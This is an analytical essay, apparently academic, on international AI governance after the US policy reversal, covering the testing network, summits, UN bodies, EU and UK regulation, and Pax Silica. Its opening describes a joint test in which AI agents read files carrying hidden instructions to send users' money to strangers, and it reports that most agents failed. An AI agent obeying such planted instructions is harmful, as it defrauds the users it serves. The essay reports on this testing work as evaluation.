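These nine ran tests on AI agents, which are language models that plan a task and carry it out with software tools. Singapore led one part of the exercise, which looked for fraud and leaks of private information. An agent might have to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. It passed if it ignored the instruction entirely and failed otherwise.

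The agents did badly, behaving safely in about 40 per cent of cases in English. In its best language, the larger of the two models behaved safely in about 57 per cent of cases, and the smaller in 35 per cent. In the earlier, conversation-only exercise, the best rates had reached about 99 per cent. The comparison is loose because the two exercises used different models and topics, but it suggests that safeguards built for chat work less well once a model can act. The testers also asked two other models to grade the agents, and these disagreed with human graders in 23 and 28 per cent of cases. For most languages, the models graded more leniently than the humans.

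Britain led the other part, on hacking. Specialists from Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran the same two sets of hacking tasks on the same two open models, and each team then varied different settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes. The testers also found that faults in the simulated computers interfered with 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

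The members divided the labour. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks, France and South Korea ran their own variations, and six governments translated the material and graded answers in their own languages. *International joint testing exercise*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the exercise as the largest the members had run.

This is strong evidence against the claim that joint testing needs a willing American leader, and it fits Snidal's argument about small groups. However, the members made the exercise easier to run by adapting tasks that researchers had already published and, for the hacking part, by using open models, which anyone can run without permission. They also cared more about learning how to test agents than about the results, and they did not name the models, so governments could not learn from the report which product was unsafe. This is close to the reduced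 programme that Keohane and Snidal would have predicted.

### The American return

The United States had not left the Network, but it was attending meetings while other members did the testing. When the Network's directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed an American representative among those present, but none from Kenya. At the meeting, the directors published the results of the third testing exercise and a research agenda on AI-generated content led by Australia and Canada.

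In December 2025 CAISI, the renamed American institute, hosted the members in San Diego. They dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became Network Coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced.

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) explains why the United States remained interested in the Network. It says that CAISI took part to promote technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests. It also credits CAISI with founding the Network, although in November 2024 CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute, under a different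 president. The administration would probably not have claimed the Network as its own if it had wanted nothing to do with it.

After San Diego the members published eight points of agreement about testing. Most are sensible and modest: evaluators should decide what to measure before they start, explain their methods, state how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. The members left harder questions open, including how much testers should reveal about methods that could help someone misuse a model. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* promised more detailed guidance later in 2026.

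That guidance appeared in July 2026, when the Network met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls the guidance the Network's first. The account lists the Network's ten members but not who came to Seoul, so it doesn't prove that an American delegation attended. Separate papers covered testing whole AI systems (Singapore), what testers should disclose (Canada), and priorities when money and time are short (France).

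| Date | Activity | Leader or host | Role of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | First joint exercise | United States, Britain, Singapore | Joint leader, and chair of the Network |
| February 2025 | Second joint exercise | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Not among the listed participants |
| July 2025 | Third joint exercise | Singapore, Britain | Not among the listed participants |
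| July 2025 | Directors' meeting, Vancouver | Network directors | Attended |
| December 2025 | San Diego meeting and new name | CAISI | Host |
| July 2026 | Seoul meeting and first guidance | Britain as coordinator | Member, and source of a text on which the guidance builds |

### A change of name, subject or depth

The new name alone would matter little. Britain had already dropped "safety" from its institute's name, and the members could have continued the same work under any name.

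The subject of the joint work changed. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described its members as bodies that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce harm. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, opens instead with trust and "confident adoption". It covers automated tests, in which software or another model grades the answers. These tests mostly measure how well a model performs a task.

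That scope omits much of what a safety institute needs to know. The members left out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of whether it helps a person do something harmful that an internet search would not. They also left out agents, the subject of their exercise a year earlier. The guidance excludes the interpretation of test results too, although in 2024 the members had planned to develop shared ways of interpreting them. The members wrote that they might return to the omitted kinds of test, and after Seoul they made agents the next priority.

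The guidance is still useful within its limits. For example, a tester who uses a poor prompt may conclude that a model cannot do something it can, so the members explain how to get a model's best performance and record each change of method. They also advise checking automated grades against human judgement, which the third exercise had shown to be necessary. A company or ministry with no testing experience could follow these steps.

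The depth of cooperation is harder to judge because it increased before it declined. The July 2025 exercise was larger than the American-led pilot and closer to real dangers. The Network published three rounds of joint testing in about eight months. Neither British account of the later meetings, in San Diego and Seoul, mentions a fourth, and the Network spent the following year mainly recording what its members agreed on.

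The joint work was fuller while the Americans were missing from the exercises and shrank once they were hosting. This fits poorly with Kindleberger's theory, because if American indifference had caused the work to shrink, it should have recovered when the Americans hosted. The coercive strand of hegemonic theory offers a better explanation: a leader who takes part with different priorities can narrow a project more than one who stays away.

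There is some evidence for that explanation. The guidance builds mainly on a draft by CAISI about automated tests, which NIST had opened for public comment until 31 March 2026, and American officials said the San Diego consensus reflected many of their own efforts. But the members also drew on British testing software, a Singaporean guide and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Automated tests are also the easiest kind to agree on, and it is normal to write guidance after several trials. Only a record of the negotiations would show whether Washington narrowed the work by refusing other members' requests for more, or simply liked the narrower work.

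### The military declaration and the G7

American influence in other forums ranged from authorship to almost none. The United States drafted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, which sets out legally non-binding norms for developing and using military AI. Just Security's *The AI Presidency* reported that by January 2025 more than 50 countries had endorsed the declaration and held working groups on how to apply it, but predicted an uncertain future for such efforts under Trump.

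If cooperation depends on a willing leader, this declaration should be among the first joint efforts to fail, because the United States alone wrote it. The number of endorsements is a poor measure of whether it has failed, because endorsements stay on the list even when nobody acts on them. Regular working groups, or changes to the endorsers' own military rules, would be better evidence that the declaration still has an effect. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States was revising its own rules by June 2026, when Trump ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

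In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies whose joint statements need American consent, agreed through the Hiroshima AI Process on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the OECD launched a framework for companies to report how they follow the code.

The framework survived the reversal. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that officials were working on a second version by early 2026. They released an update in May alongside a meeting of G7 technology ministers, but the texts from the leaders' June summit in Évian, France, did not mention it.

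The leaders had already moved away from the subject in their 2025 statement, which focused on AI's demand for electricity and the danger of missing out on the technology. A commentary in Lawfare noted that the statement omitted threats such as deepfake fraud and AI-assisted biological weapons. At Évian they agreed on protecting children, including safety built into products from the start, chatbots suited to a user's age, and coordinated action against AI-generated abuse material. They also discussed sharing information about incidents. Washington therefore did not block every agreement about harm, but the older framework for the most advanced models depended on lower-ranking officials.

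### Washington signs in New Delhi

India hosted the fourth AI summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration. The copy published by India's embassy in Belgrade lists 87 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund (AI Impact Summit, 2026). Brookings gives a total of 92, perhaps because more governments signed later.

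Washington had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier, so American cooperation increased if measured only by signatures. Much of the difference is due to the new text, which contains the word "voluntary" ten times. Its signatories mostly "take note" of initiatives that others will run, including a charter on access to AI and a library of testing tools. The text has a short passage on "secure and trusted" AI but does not use the word "safety". It also omits the Paris text's support for a United Nations dialogue on AI governance.

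In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), the head of the American delegation, told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He dismissed some international efforts as purely symbolic and others as a sacrifice of national self-determination. His government then endorsed a declaration with no enforceable commitments. Brookings took this as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. Washington's conduct in the Network is consistent with that reading.

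India wanted access to AI, skills and economic growth, and would have had reason to choose those themes under any American president. It is therefore uncertain whether the rest of the world had moved to the American position, as a theorist of coercion could argue. Britain, which had also declined to sign in Paris, signed as well. It is fair to conclude that Washington returned to the summit declarations once they contained commitments it was already willing to make.

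### The United Nations goes ahead

The United Nations offers a better test of whether other countries can act against American wishes, because the United States has no veto in the General Assembly. In August 2025 the Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The resolution created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess research on AI and a Global Dialogue in which all governments could discuss how to manage it.

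The absence of a vote is significant because American diplomats were evidently willing to oppose a text alone. At the same meeting, the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Yet it let the AI resolution pass, a month after the AI Action Plan.

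The United States objected six months later, when the General Assembly appointed the members of the AI panel. Lauren Lovelace of the American mission called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate", according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. The United States requested a recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, and lost by 117 to 2 on 12 February 2026. Only Paraguay voted with it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The other 72 of the 193 members did not vote, and some may have wanted to avoid offending either side.

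The vote clearly contradicted the prediction that dependent states follow the leader, at least where they could have followed without losing anything. Japan, South Korea and the European allies rely on American protection and could have abstained. But voting for a panel of scientists also demands little of a government, and Washington does not seem to have attached a penalty to it. A government might defy the United States over the panel and still give way on a law that affects American companies.

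The panel, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in July 2026. It warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought that doing so would politicise the panel's work. That choice protects the panel from the American charge of overreach, but it leaves governments free to do nothing with the findings.

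The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Kratsios had complained in New Delhi that it maintained "a general atmosphere of fear", but the United States still sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in his office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Sending an adviser let the United States take part without giving the meeting much political weight.

Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the dialogue's four themes, so it was more prominent there than in the G7 leaders' texts, as one would expect if the need for American consent were the obstacle. The comparison is imperfect because the consultations before Geneva drew more than 1,500 written submissions from many kinds of organisation. Most of the groups outside government ranked safety first, while governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first. For many governments, losing the United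 States as an advocate of safety testing was probably not the most pressing problem.

Some specialists who spoke to Tanner and colleagues about the meeting thought it gave developing countries their first real chance to influence global AI policy, while others found the discussion abstract. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, the last meeting under its present mandate. The panel's members serve until February 2029.

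### China's new organisation

China has tried to offer an alternative. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and in July 2026, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials present the organization as a way for countries to work together on innovation and build up their own AI capacity.

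The signatories committed to creating an organisation, and it is not clear that they committed to much else. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which speakers saw few high-level signatories, no Western participants and few African ones. The speakers described the event as more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments, and noted that China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Their verdict may prove too harsh, because they were mostly looking at China from outside and the organisation was only days old.

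Unlike the United States in the 1930s, China wants to take over as leader. Just Security was already describing Beijing's campaign for its own approach to AI governance before Trump took office, so the reversal did not prompt China's offer, though it may have made it more attractive. If the new organisation begins to pay for shared testing or computing, that would support the idea that public goods need a leader, though not necessarily an American one. The evidence would favour neither side if the organisation only held conferences.

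### How much there was to lose

A defender of hegemonic theory can point out that almost everything that survived is weak. The Network issues advice, the Hiroshima framework is voluntary, the New Delhi signatories only took note of initiatives, and the United Nations panel makes no recommendations. On this reading, once Washington lost interest, other governments kept the institutions in name only.

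But most of these bodies were just as weak under Biden. The Hiroshima process was voluntary from the start, and the Network's founders had made no firm commitments to each other. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) found that governments had kept control of international AI policy throughout and had mostly made non-binding commitments. Weak agreements in 2026 are therefore evidence of American neglect only where the earlier ones were stronger. The clearest cases are the G7 leaders' retreat from addressing the risks of advanced models and the Network's narrower guidance.

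The same fact weakens the case for Keohane. Governments can easily maintain an institution that requires little of them, so its survival is weaker evidence for his theory than the survival of a trade treaty would be. In the month of the Paris summit, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argued in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that many overlapping bodies would cope with a failure better than one central body. They were right that work could carry on elsewhere. But another body can replace a failed one only if it can do the same job, and neither a panel in New York nor a dialogue in Geneva tests AI models.

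The July 2025 exercise is the strongest evidence for the institutionalists, because it required months of work from nine participants and the United States was apparently not one of them. It refutes the strict claim that nobody else would supply joint testing. A more cautious follower of Kindleberger could still argue that a willing American government would have taken the Network further, perhaps by persuading developers to give foreign testers access to models before release. That is plausible, but the only exercise the United States helped to lead used a model that anyone could download.

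## Whether other governments followed the American change of course

Governments that kept testing models together without American help could still have changed their own policies to please Washington, as the coercive strand of hegemonic theory predicts. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes a shift away from AI risk in the G7, NATO, the Munich Security Conference and national legislation. Kraus thought the Trump administration was the main cause but not the only one.

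Three questions help to show whether a government followed the United States or changed course at the same time by coincidence. Did it begin to change course before January 2025? Is there a record of American pressure? Did it have sufficient domestic reasons to change?

The evidence is seldom conclusive about whether a government changed course because of American pressure or for domestic reasons. A change that began before the pressure may still have sped up because of it. The lack of a recorded threat is weak evidence that there was no pressure, since governments can guess what Washington wants and rarely admit to giving in. Domestic reasons are also too easy to find, because nearly every government in 2025 wanted growth. A specific reason is stronger evidence, such as a lobby that had opposed a particular law for years.

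### American pressure on foreign technology rules

Days after his inauguration, Trump told the World Economic Forum that European fines on Apple, Google and Meta were "a form of taxation". In February 2025 he signed an order describing plans to use tariffs against foreign measures, such as taxes on digital services, that harmed American companies. The next month his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, published the government's annual list of foreign trade barriers, which gave more attention to digital rules than the 2024 edition had. Greer told a House hearing that the United States could "in no case" allow discrimination to weaken its advantage in digital technology. By August, according to Kraus, the administration had also lobbied against putting the EU's AI Act into effect.

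This is good evidence of pressure, but most of the pressure concerned taxes, fines and data rules. The lobbying over the AI Act is the clearest case of pressure on a particular AI law. Governments elsewhere could still see that strict AI rules might bring tariffs, and Vance had told them in Paris that Washington opposed such rules.

### Britain's refusal to sign in Paris

Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris declaration on 11 February 2025. A spokesman for the prime minister said, "This isn't about the US," according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). He said that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and left out harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House of Lords, gave the same reasons five months later and added that Britain had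 signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. The Law Gazette wrote that the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", since Britain found the text too vague while Vance objected to heavy regulation.

The British explanation is plausible, because the declaration said little about security. But the government was not entirely convincing about what it knew of the American position. By the day before the refusal, American objections to the wording were public, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had called the United States an "unignorable force", as City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reported. Yet the prime minister's spokesman told journalists on the Tuesday that his office was "not aware of the US reasons or position".

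Britain's later conduct also fits poorly with its explanation for refusing to sign the Paris declaration. In February 2026 it signed the New Delhi declaration, which was no clearer about global governance or security. Britain made the same choice as the United States at both summits, but two summits are too few to establish a pattern, and no published evidence shows that American officials asked Britain to refuse in Paris.

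### A new name for the British institute

Three days after Vance's speech, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed dangers the institute would study, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the interior ministry, but would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

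Hogarth's account suggests that the substance of Britain's change came before Trump's return to office, though Kraus notes that in 2023 Britain had promised the institute would study bias and misinformation. Those subjects made some Republicans suspicious of AI safety. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, accused one AI policy group of promoting safety standards in line with "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". Britain dropped bias and free speech, the part of the institute's work most likely to annoy Washington, and kept the tests of dangerous models.

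Kyle (2025) gave domestic reasons for the new name in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He said that it matched what the public expected of such a body, and that other programmes in his department already dealt with bias. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, and warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The letter makes it unlikely that the government had adopted Vance's view of safety.

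Britain renamed its institute almost four months before the United States renamed its own, so it was not copying an American decision. The timing and the choice of what to drop suggest that it may well have been adapting to American preferences, but this mostly affected how Britain described its work.

### The missing British AI bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Its commitment was already vaguer by July 2024. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". UKTN (2024) noted that this was not an explicit commitment to a bill. In November, the month Trump won the election, Kyle still said he would legislate within a year.

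On the morning of Vance's speech, a member of the House of Commons asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether the cancellation of Biden's order had affected the drafting of Britain's AI bill. "There is no Bill at the moment," Vallance replied, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Science Minister* (2025). He said that discussions were continuing and a consultation would follow, but did not say whether Trump's decision had made a difference. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, a member of the governing Labour Party, later said the committee had asked Vallance whether the bill had been delayed in response to criticism from Vance and Elon Musk, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump Camp*.

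In April 2025 Vallance said that the proposed law would focus on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, according to Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*. It would thus have applied mainly to systems that did not yet exist. Kyle later delayed the bill by at least a year so that it could cover copyright as well as safety, Tech Monitor reported. In July Twycross still promised legislation, provided that it fitted "a broader global approach". But the King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill, according to SCL's *King’s Speech 2026* (2026).

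Copyright was a domestic reason for delay. Writers and artists objected to developers training models on their work, and Vallance had told the committee in February that the government wanted to give them more control. He also argued that it was "pretty pointless" for one country to have completely different rules from everyone else. That argument would have applied under any American president, but it was stronger once Washington had given up on common safeguards.

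Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* noted that the media explained Britain's change of direction as an attempt to avoid American tariffs. This shows what commentators believed, but it doesn't establish that the United States made a threat. According to Chatham House, the government had turned from its pledge to regulate towards attracting American investment. The two governments also agreed to cooperate on nuclear power, quantum computing and AI. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quoted a lawyer who thought Britain would find it hard to encourage American investment without compromising its approach to regulation. A leading power can attract followers as well as threaten them, and in this case there is better evidence of attraction than of threats.

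Britain's record on other technology rules does not suggest that it generally follows the United States. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, took credit as AI minister for a ban on social media for under-16s and a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. He also boasted of standing up to "the richest man in the world", presumably Musk.

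By October 2026 the British government had returned its attention to AI safety. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said that the government would consider using a cybersecurity bill to address the reporting of serious AI incidents and autonomous systems that evade human control. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that the government had proposed a clause giving it broad powers to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. The American government would have strong reason to object, since most leading developers are American.

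On 30 November the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants countries to agree that humans must be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, that developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts must be able to check their precautions. He also wants to direct AI towards science and medicine and keep it from people who would misuse it.

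Burnham still has no timetable for a dedicated AI law. He told MPs that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee on human rights had called for comprehensive legislation in September, but the government stressed the role of existing regulators in its reply. The preference for common international rules has lasted through a change of prime minister and a renewed interest in safety, which suggests it was more than an excuse invented for Trump in 2025. Britain's renewed interest in safety is weaker evidence of independence from the United States, because American policy had shifted again by then.

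### Delays and new rules in the European Union

In the first half of 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI liability directive, which dealt with compensation for harm caused by AI. The timing is consistent with American pressure, but Kraus notes that France had questioned the proposal well before Trump's election.

France's position on the AI Act had also reversed before then. In 2022 it proposed extending the act to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. About 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for those models and calling for companies to regulate themselves. In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and the French developer Mistral had raised €105 million. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former minister and founding member of President Macron's party, warned that the cost of complying with the act "could kill Mistral". Protecting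 Mistral thus gave France a reason to resist regulation while Biden was still promoting AI safety.

While American officials lobbied against the AI Act, the EU went ahead with a code of practice for general-purpose models, which had no British equivalent. The code covers transparency, safety and security, and most large AI companies agreed to follow it. Chatham House saw it as part of a softer European approach and thought it vulnerable to political pressure because it is not binding. However, the code explains how companies can meet obligations that the act already imposes, so a company that refuses to sign still has to obey the law. The EU kept rules for the most advanced models, which are the ones American developers care about most.

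The largest retreat came in the summer of 2026, when the EU finished its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its technology laws. The package deferred the AI Act's obligations for high-risk uses by 16 months, according to Tanner and colleagues. The act's transparency rules still took effect on 2 August. In Geneva that July, the EU's representative warned other governments against a race to the bottom.

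Chatham House attributed Europe's shift to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth, without ranking them. Spending on digital lobbying in Brussels reportedly rose by more than 50 per cent over the four years to 2025, reaching $175 million. Some of that money probably came from American companies, so industry lobbying and American influence are hard to separate completely. But the companies were lobbying long before their president backed their position, and European firms wanted a delay too. In 2025 the Swedish prime minister also called for pausing the act's introduction.

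The choice to delay the high-risk rules also suggests that Europeans were responding to their own companies, since the delay helps European firms that build or use high-risk systems as well as American ones. If the EU had mainly wanted to satisfy the United States, it would have had more reason to suspend the duties on general-purpose models. American threats may have made the delay longer or easier to pass, but it had enough support in Europe without them.

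### The G7 statement of 2025

In June 2025, G7 leaders issued their *Statement on AI for Prosperity* in Canada, promising to promote growth and help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI. The statement does not contain the word "safety". G7 leaders had been more cautious in 2023, when they began the Hiroshima AI Process, and at their 2024 summit in Italy they listened to Pope Francis call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

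Kraus found that the G7's texts were enthusiastic about AI from 2016 to 2018 and became more worried only after ChatGPT. Ministers' 2024 texts, which included an action plan for "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" at work, still mentioned risks repeatedly. The sharpest change came at the first summit after Trump's return, which suggests that he influenced it, although leaders could have drifted back towards enthusiasm without him. Members were also quarrelling with him that year over tariffs, Ukraine and his talk of annexing Canada, the summit's host, so AI was an easy subject on which to give way.

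The statement shows what seven governments, including the United States, could agree to sign, so it is poor evidence of what the other six wanted. Britain, Canada, France and Japan took part in the International Network's joint test of AI agents, published the following month. They accepted American wording in the statement while continuing safety work that the United States had left to them.

### New laws in South Korea and Japan

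South Korea's National Assembly passed a national AI law in December 2024, before Trump took office, so the vote could not have been a reaction to his policy. Japan passed its own national AI law in 2025, after the Trump administration had turned against AI regulation.

Neither the South Korean nor the Japanese law clearly defied the United States. Kraus counts both as part of the wider retreat from safety. Some commentators called the South Korean law "far more innovation-friendly" than the EU's, and the Japanese law's official title refers to promoting research and the use of AI. Both governments had their own industries to encourage. The American turn against regulation did not stop these allies from legislating, but their laws do not show that either country would have kept a stricter law if the United States had threatened it.

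### Following, shared causes and resistance

Governments had begun to worry more about missing out on AI before Trump returned. NATO was already planning in 2024 to adopt new technologies more quickly. In Ipsos polls, optimism about AI products rose by ten percentage points in France and Germany between 2022 and 2024, and by four in the United States. These changes support the view that growth, lobbying and the success of the technology affected many countries at once, but they cannot explain why Britain renamed its institute three days after Vance's speech.

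| Decision | Began before January 2025? | Record of American pressure | Reason at home | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's refusal in Paris | No sign of it | American objections to the text, but no known demand on Britain | Little on security in the text | Possible following |
| Britain's new institute name | The security work did | Vance's speech, but no known demand | Public expectations | Following, mainly in language |
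| Britain's missing AI bill | Partly | General threats over technology rules | Copyright and investment | Shared cause, perhaps with American influence |
| EU withdrawal of the liability proposal | French opposition did | General threats over technology rules | Growth and industry | Shared cause |
| EU code of practice | The underlying law did | Lobbying against the AI Act | Existing legal duties | Resistance |
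| EU Digital Omnibus | Industry's campaign did | Lobbying against the AI Act | Growth and industry | Mainly shared cause |
| G7 statement | Not clearly | Washington's consent was necessary | Growth | Following in a joint text |
| South Korean law | Yes | None known | Support for industry | Independent choice |
| Japanese law | Unclear | None known | Support for industry | Independent choice, with mild resistance |

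The clearest signs that other governments followed the United States are changes in names and statements, which are easy to make. Governments that delayed or withdrew laws usually had reasons that predated the reversal. The EU's code is the best example of resistance, because Brussels continued with it despite a record of American lobbying.

Dependence on Washington does not explain this pattern well. Japan and South Korea passed new laws despite relying on American protection, while the EU, which can retaliate more in a trade dispute, delayed an existing one. This comparison is rough, because the EU had much stricter rules to retreat from. Putnam's theory explains France better, because a domestic company and its political allies there already wanted the lighter rules that Washington later demanded.

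## Whether Washington withdrew or built a different kind of cooperation

In December 2025, the same month it hosted the testing network in San Diego, the United States founded its own international group, Pax Silica. The State Department runs it to secure supplies of the chips, minerals and energy that AI depends on. Seven governments signed its declaration at the launch, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The administration also promoted exports of American AI and made technology deals with individual governments.

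A government that does all this is still leading, but it may have changed what it supplies, from testing methods that anyone can use to benefits it can reserve for partners.

### Exports and bilateral deals

Trump ordered the creation of an AI export programme on the day he published the AI Action Plan. Kratsios announced the details in New Delhi in February 2026, during the visit when he rejected global governance of AI. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) describes a plan to combine American technology with products from a partner country's leading AI companies, which should help the partner build its own industry. Buyers could get finance through the World Bank, the US Export-Import Bank and an American development lender. A "tech corps" within the Peace Corps would help foreign public services use AI.

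Most of this is commerce with government support. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who defined success by use when he described the objective as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware all over the world". In Werbach's reading, Washington now counts AI as American if it runs on American chips and models, whether or not the user's government has accepted any commitments. Any customer can meet that standard, whereas a club must be able to exclude some potential members.

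The bilateral deals are closer to cooperation, because both governments take on tasks. In September and October 2025 the United States signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea. The British deal provided for CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute to work together on measuring advanced models, so some of the testing agenda continued between pairs of governments. American officials paused talks on that deal in December 2025, during disputes over food standards and Britain's tax on digital services. A leader can use a benefit as leverage in this way only if it can withhold that benefit.

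Washington kept adding to these arrangements in 2026. In January it launched an AI research partnership with Israel, which the *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026) presents as a cornerstone of Pax Silica. Scott and Pan mention an agreement with India on "pro-innovation regulation" and digital infrastructure, and one with Japan that partly covers critical materials for AI. In June Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, reaffirmed American ties with the United Arab Emirates, with which Washington has an AI Acceleration Partnership, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

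### What Pax Silica's members promise and receive

The members of Pax Silica have promised one another very little. In the *Pax Silica Declaration* of December 2025, they "encourage" partnerships across the AI supply chain, "seek" to build trusted data networks, and "intend" to cooperate more closely on security, acting "as appropriate". The main benefit they offer is to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. No member committed to deliver a set number of chips or to keep supplying a partner during a shortage. The declaration also does not define a trusted partner, so the big suppliers are free to choose who counts as one.

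The Pax Silica declaration is milder than the AI Action Plan, which proposed penalties for allies that undercut American export controls. In the declaration, members recognised the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies", so each government keeps its own rules.

Ten more members joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Tanner and colleagues report that this brought the total to 24 and that Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, cites a Euronews report in which the European Commission confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding.

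At the same summit the United States and 34 other countries signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They supported a "pro-growth regulatory environment", planned joint research on energy and chips, and aimed to widen access to computing power. They also agreed to "explore opportunities" to export AI technology together. Governments could sign without belonging to Pax Silica, as Bahrain did, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

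Thirty-four governments had endorsed wording close to the American view of AI regulation, as the coercive strand of hegemonic theory would predict. But the wording is so loose that a government with strict rules could sign it without changing those rules.

The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 is more specific. The United States signed it with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) sets out its contents from the State Department's press release. The signatories agreed on two kinds of asset to protect:

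- **Sensitive technologies** include materials, know-how and manufacturing capacity as well as finished goods. The concern is that a hostile actor could steal or buy them and gain a military, intelligence or economic advantage.
- **Critical infrastructure** covers ports, transport, energy networks and the data systems that coordinate them, where disruption or hostile control could damage essential services.

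They also proposed five working groups, on policies that favour innovation, the adoption of AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security.

Even so, the declaration contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. The report listed Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission as expected to sign later that week. It also described fears among some EU members that the American rules were too broad and would reduce their control over their own technology policy.

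| Text | Signatories | What they agree to do | What they may receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at the launch, 25 by August 2026 | Cooperate on supply chains, investment security and enforcement of their own rules | Efforts to give trusted partners access to AI technology |
| AI opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 | Support growth-friendly regulation and joint research | Wider access to computing power, and a possible share in joint exports |
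| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Protect two agreed classes of asset and set up working groups | Shared protection of supply chains and access to new technology |

Pax Silica therefore counts as cooperation through shared statements and group membership, while common rules and joint technical work are still proposals.

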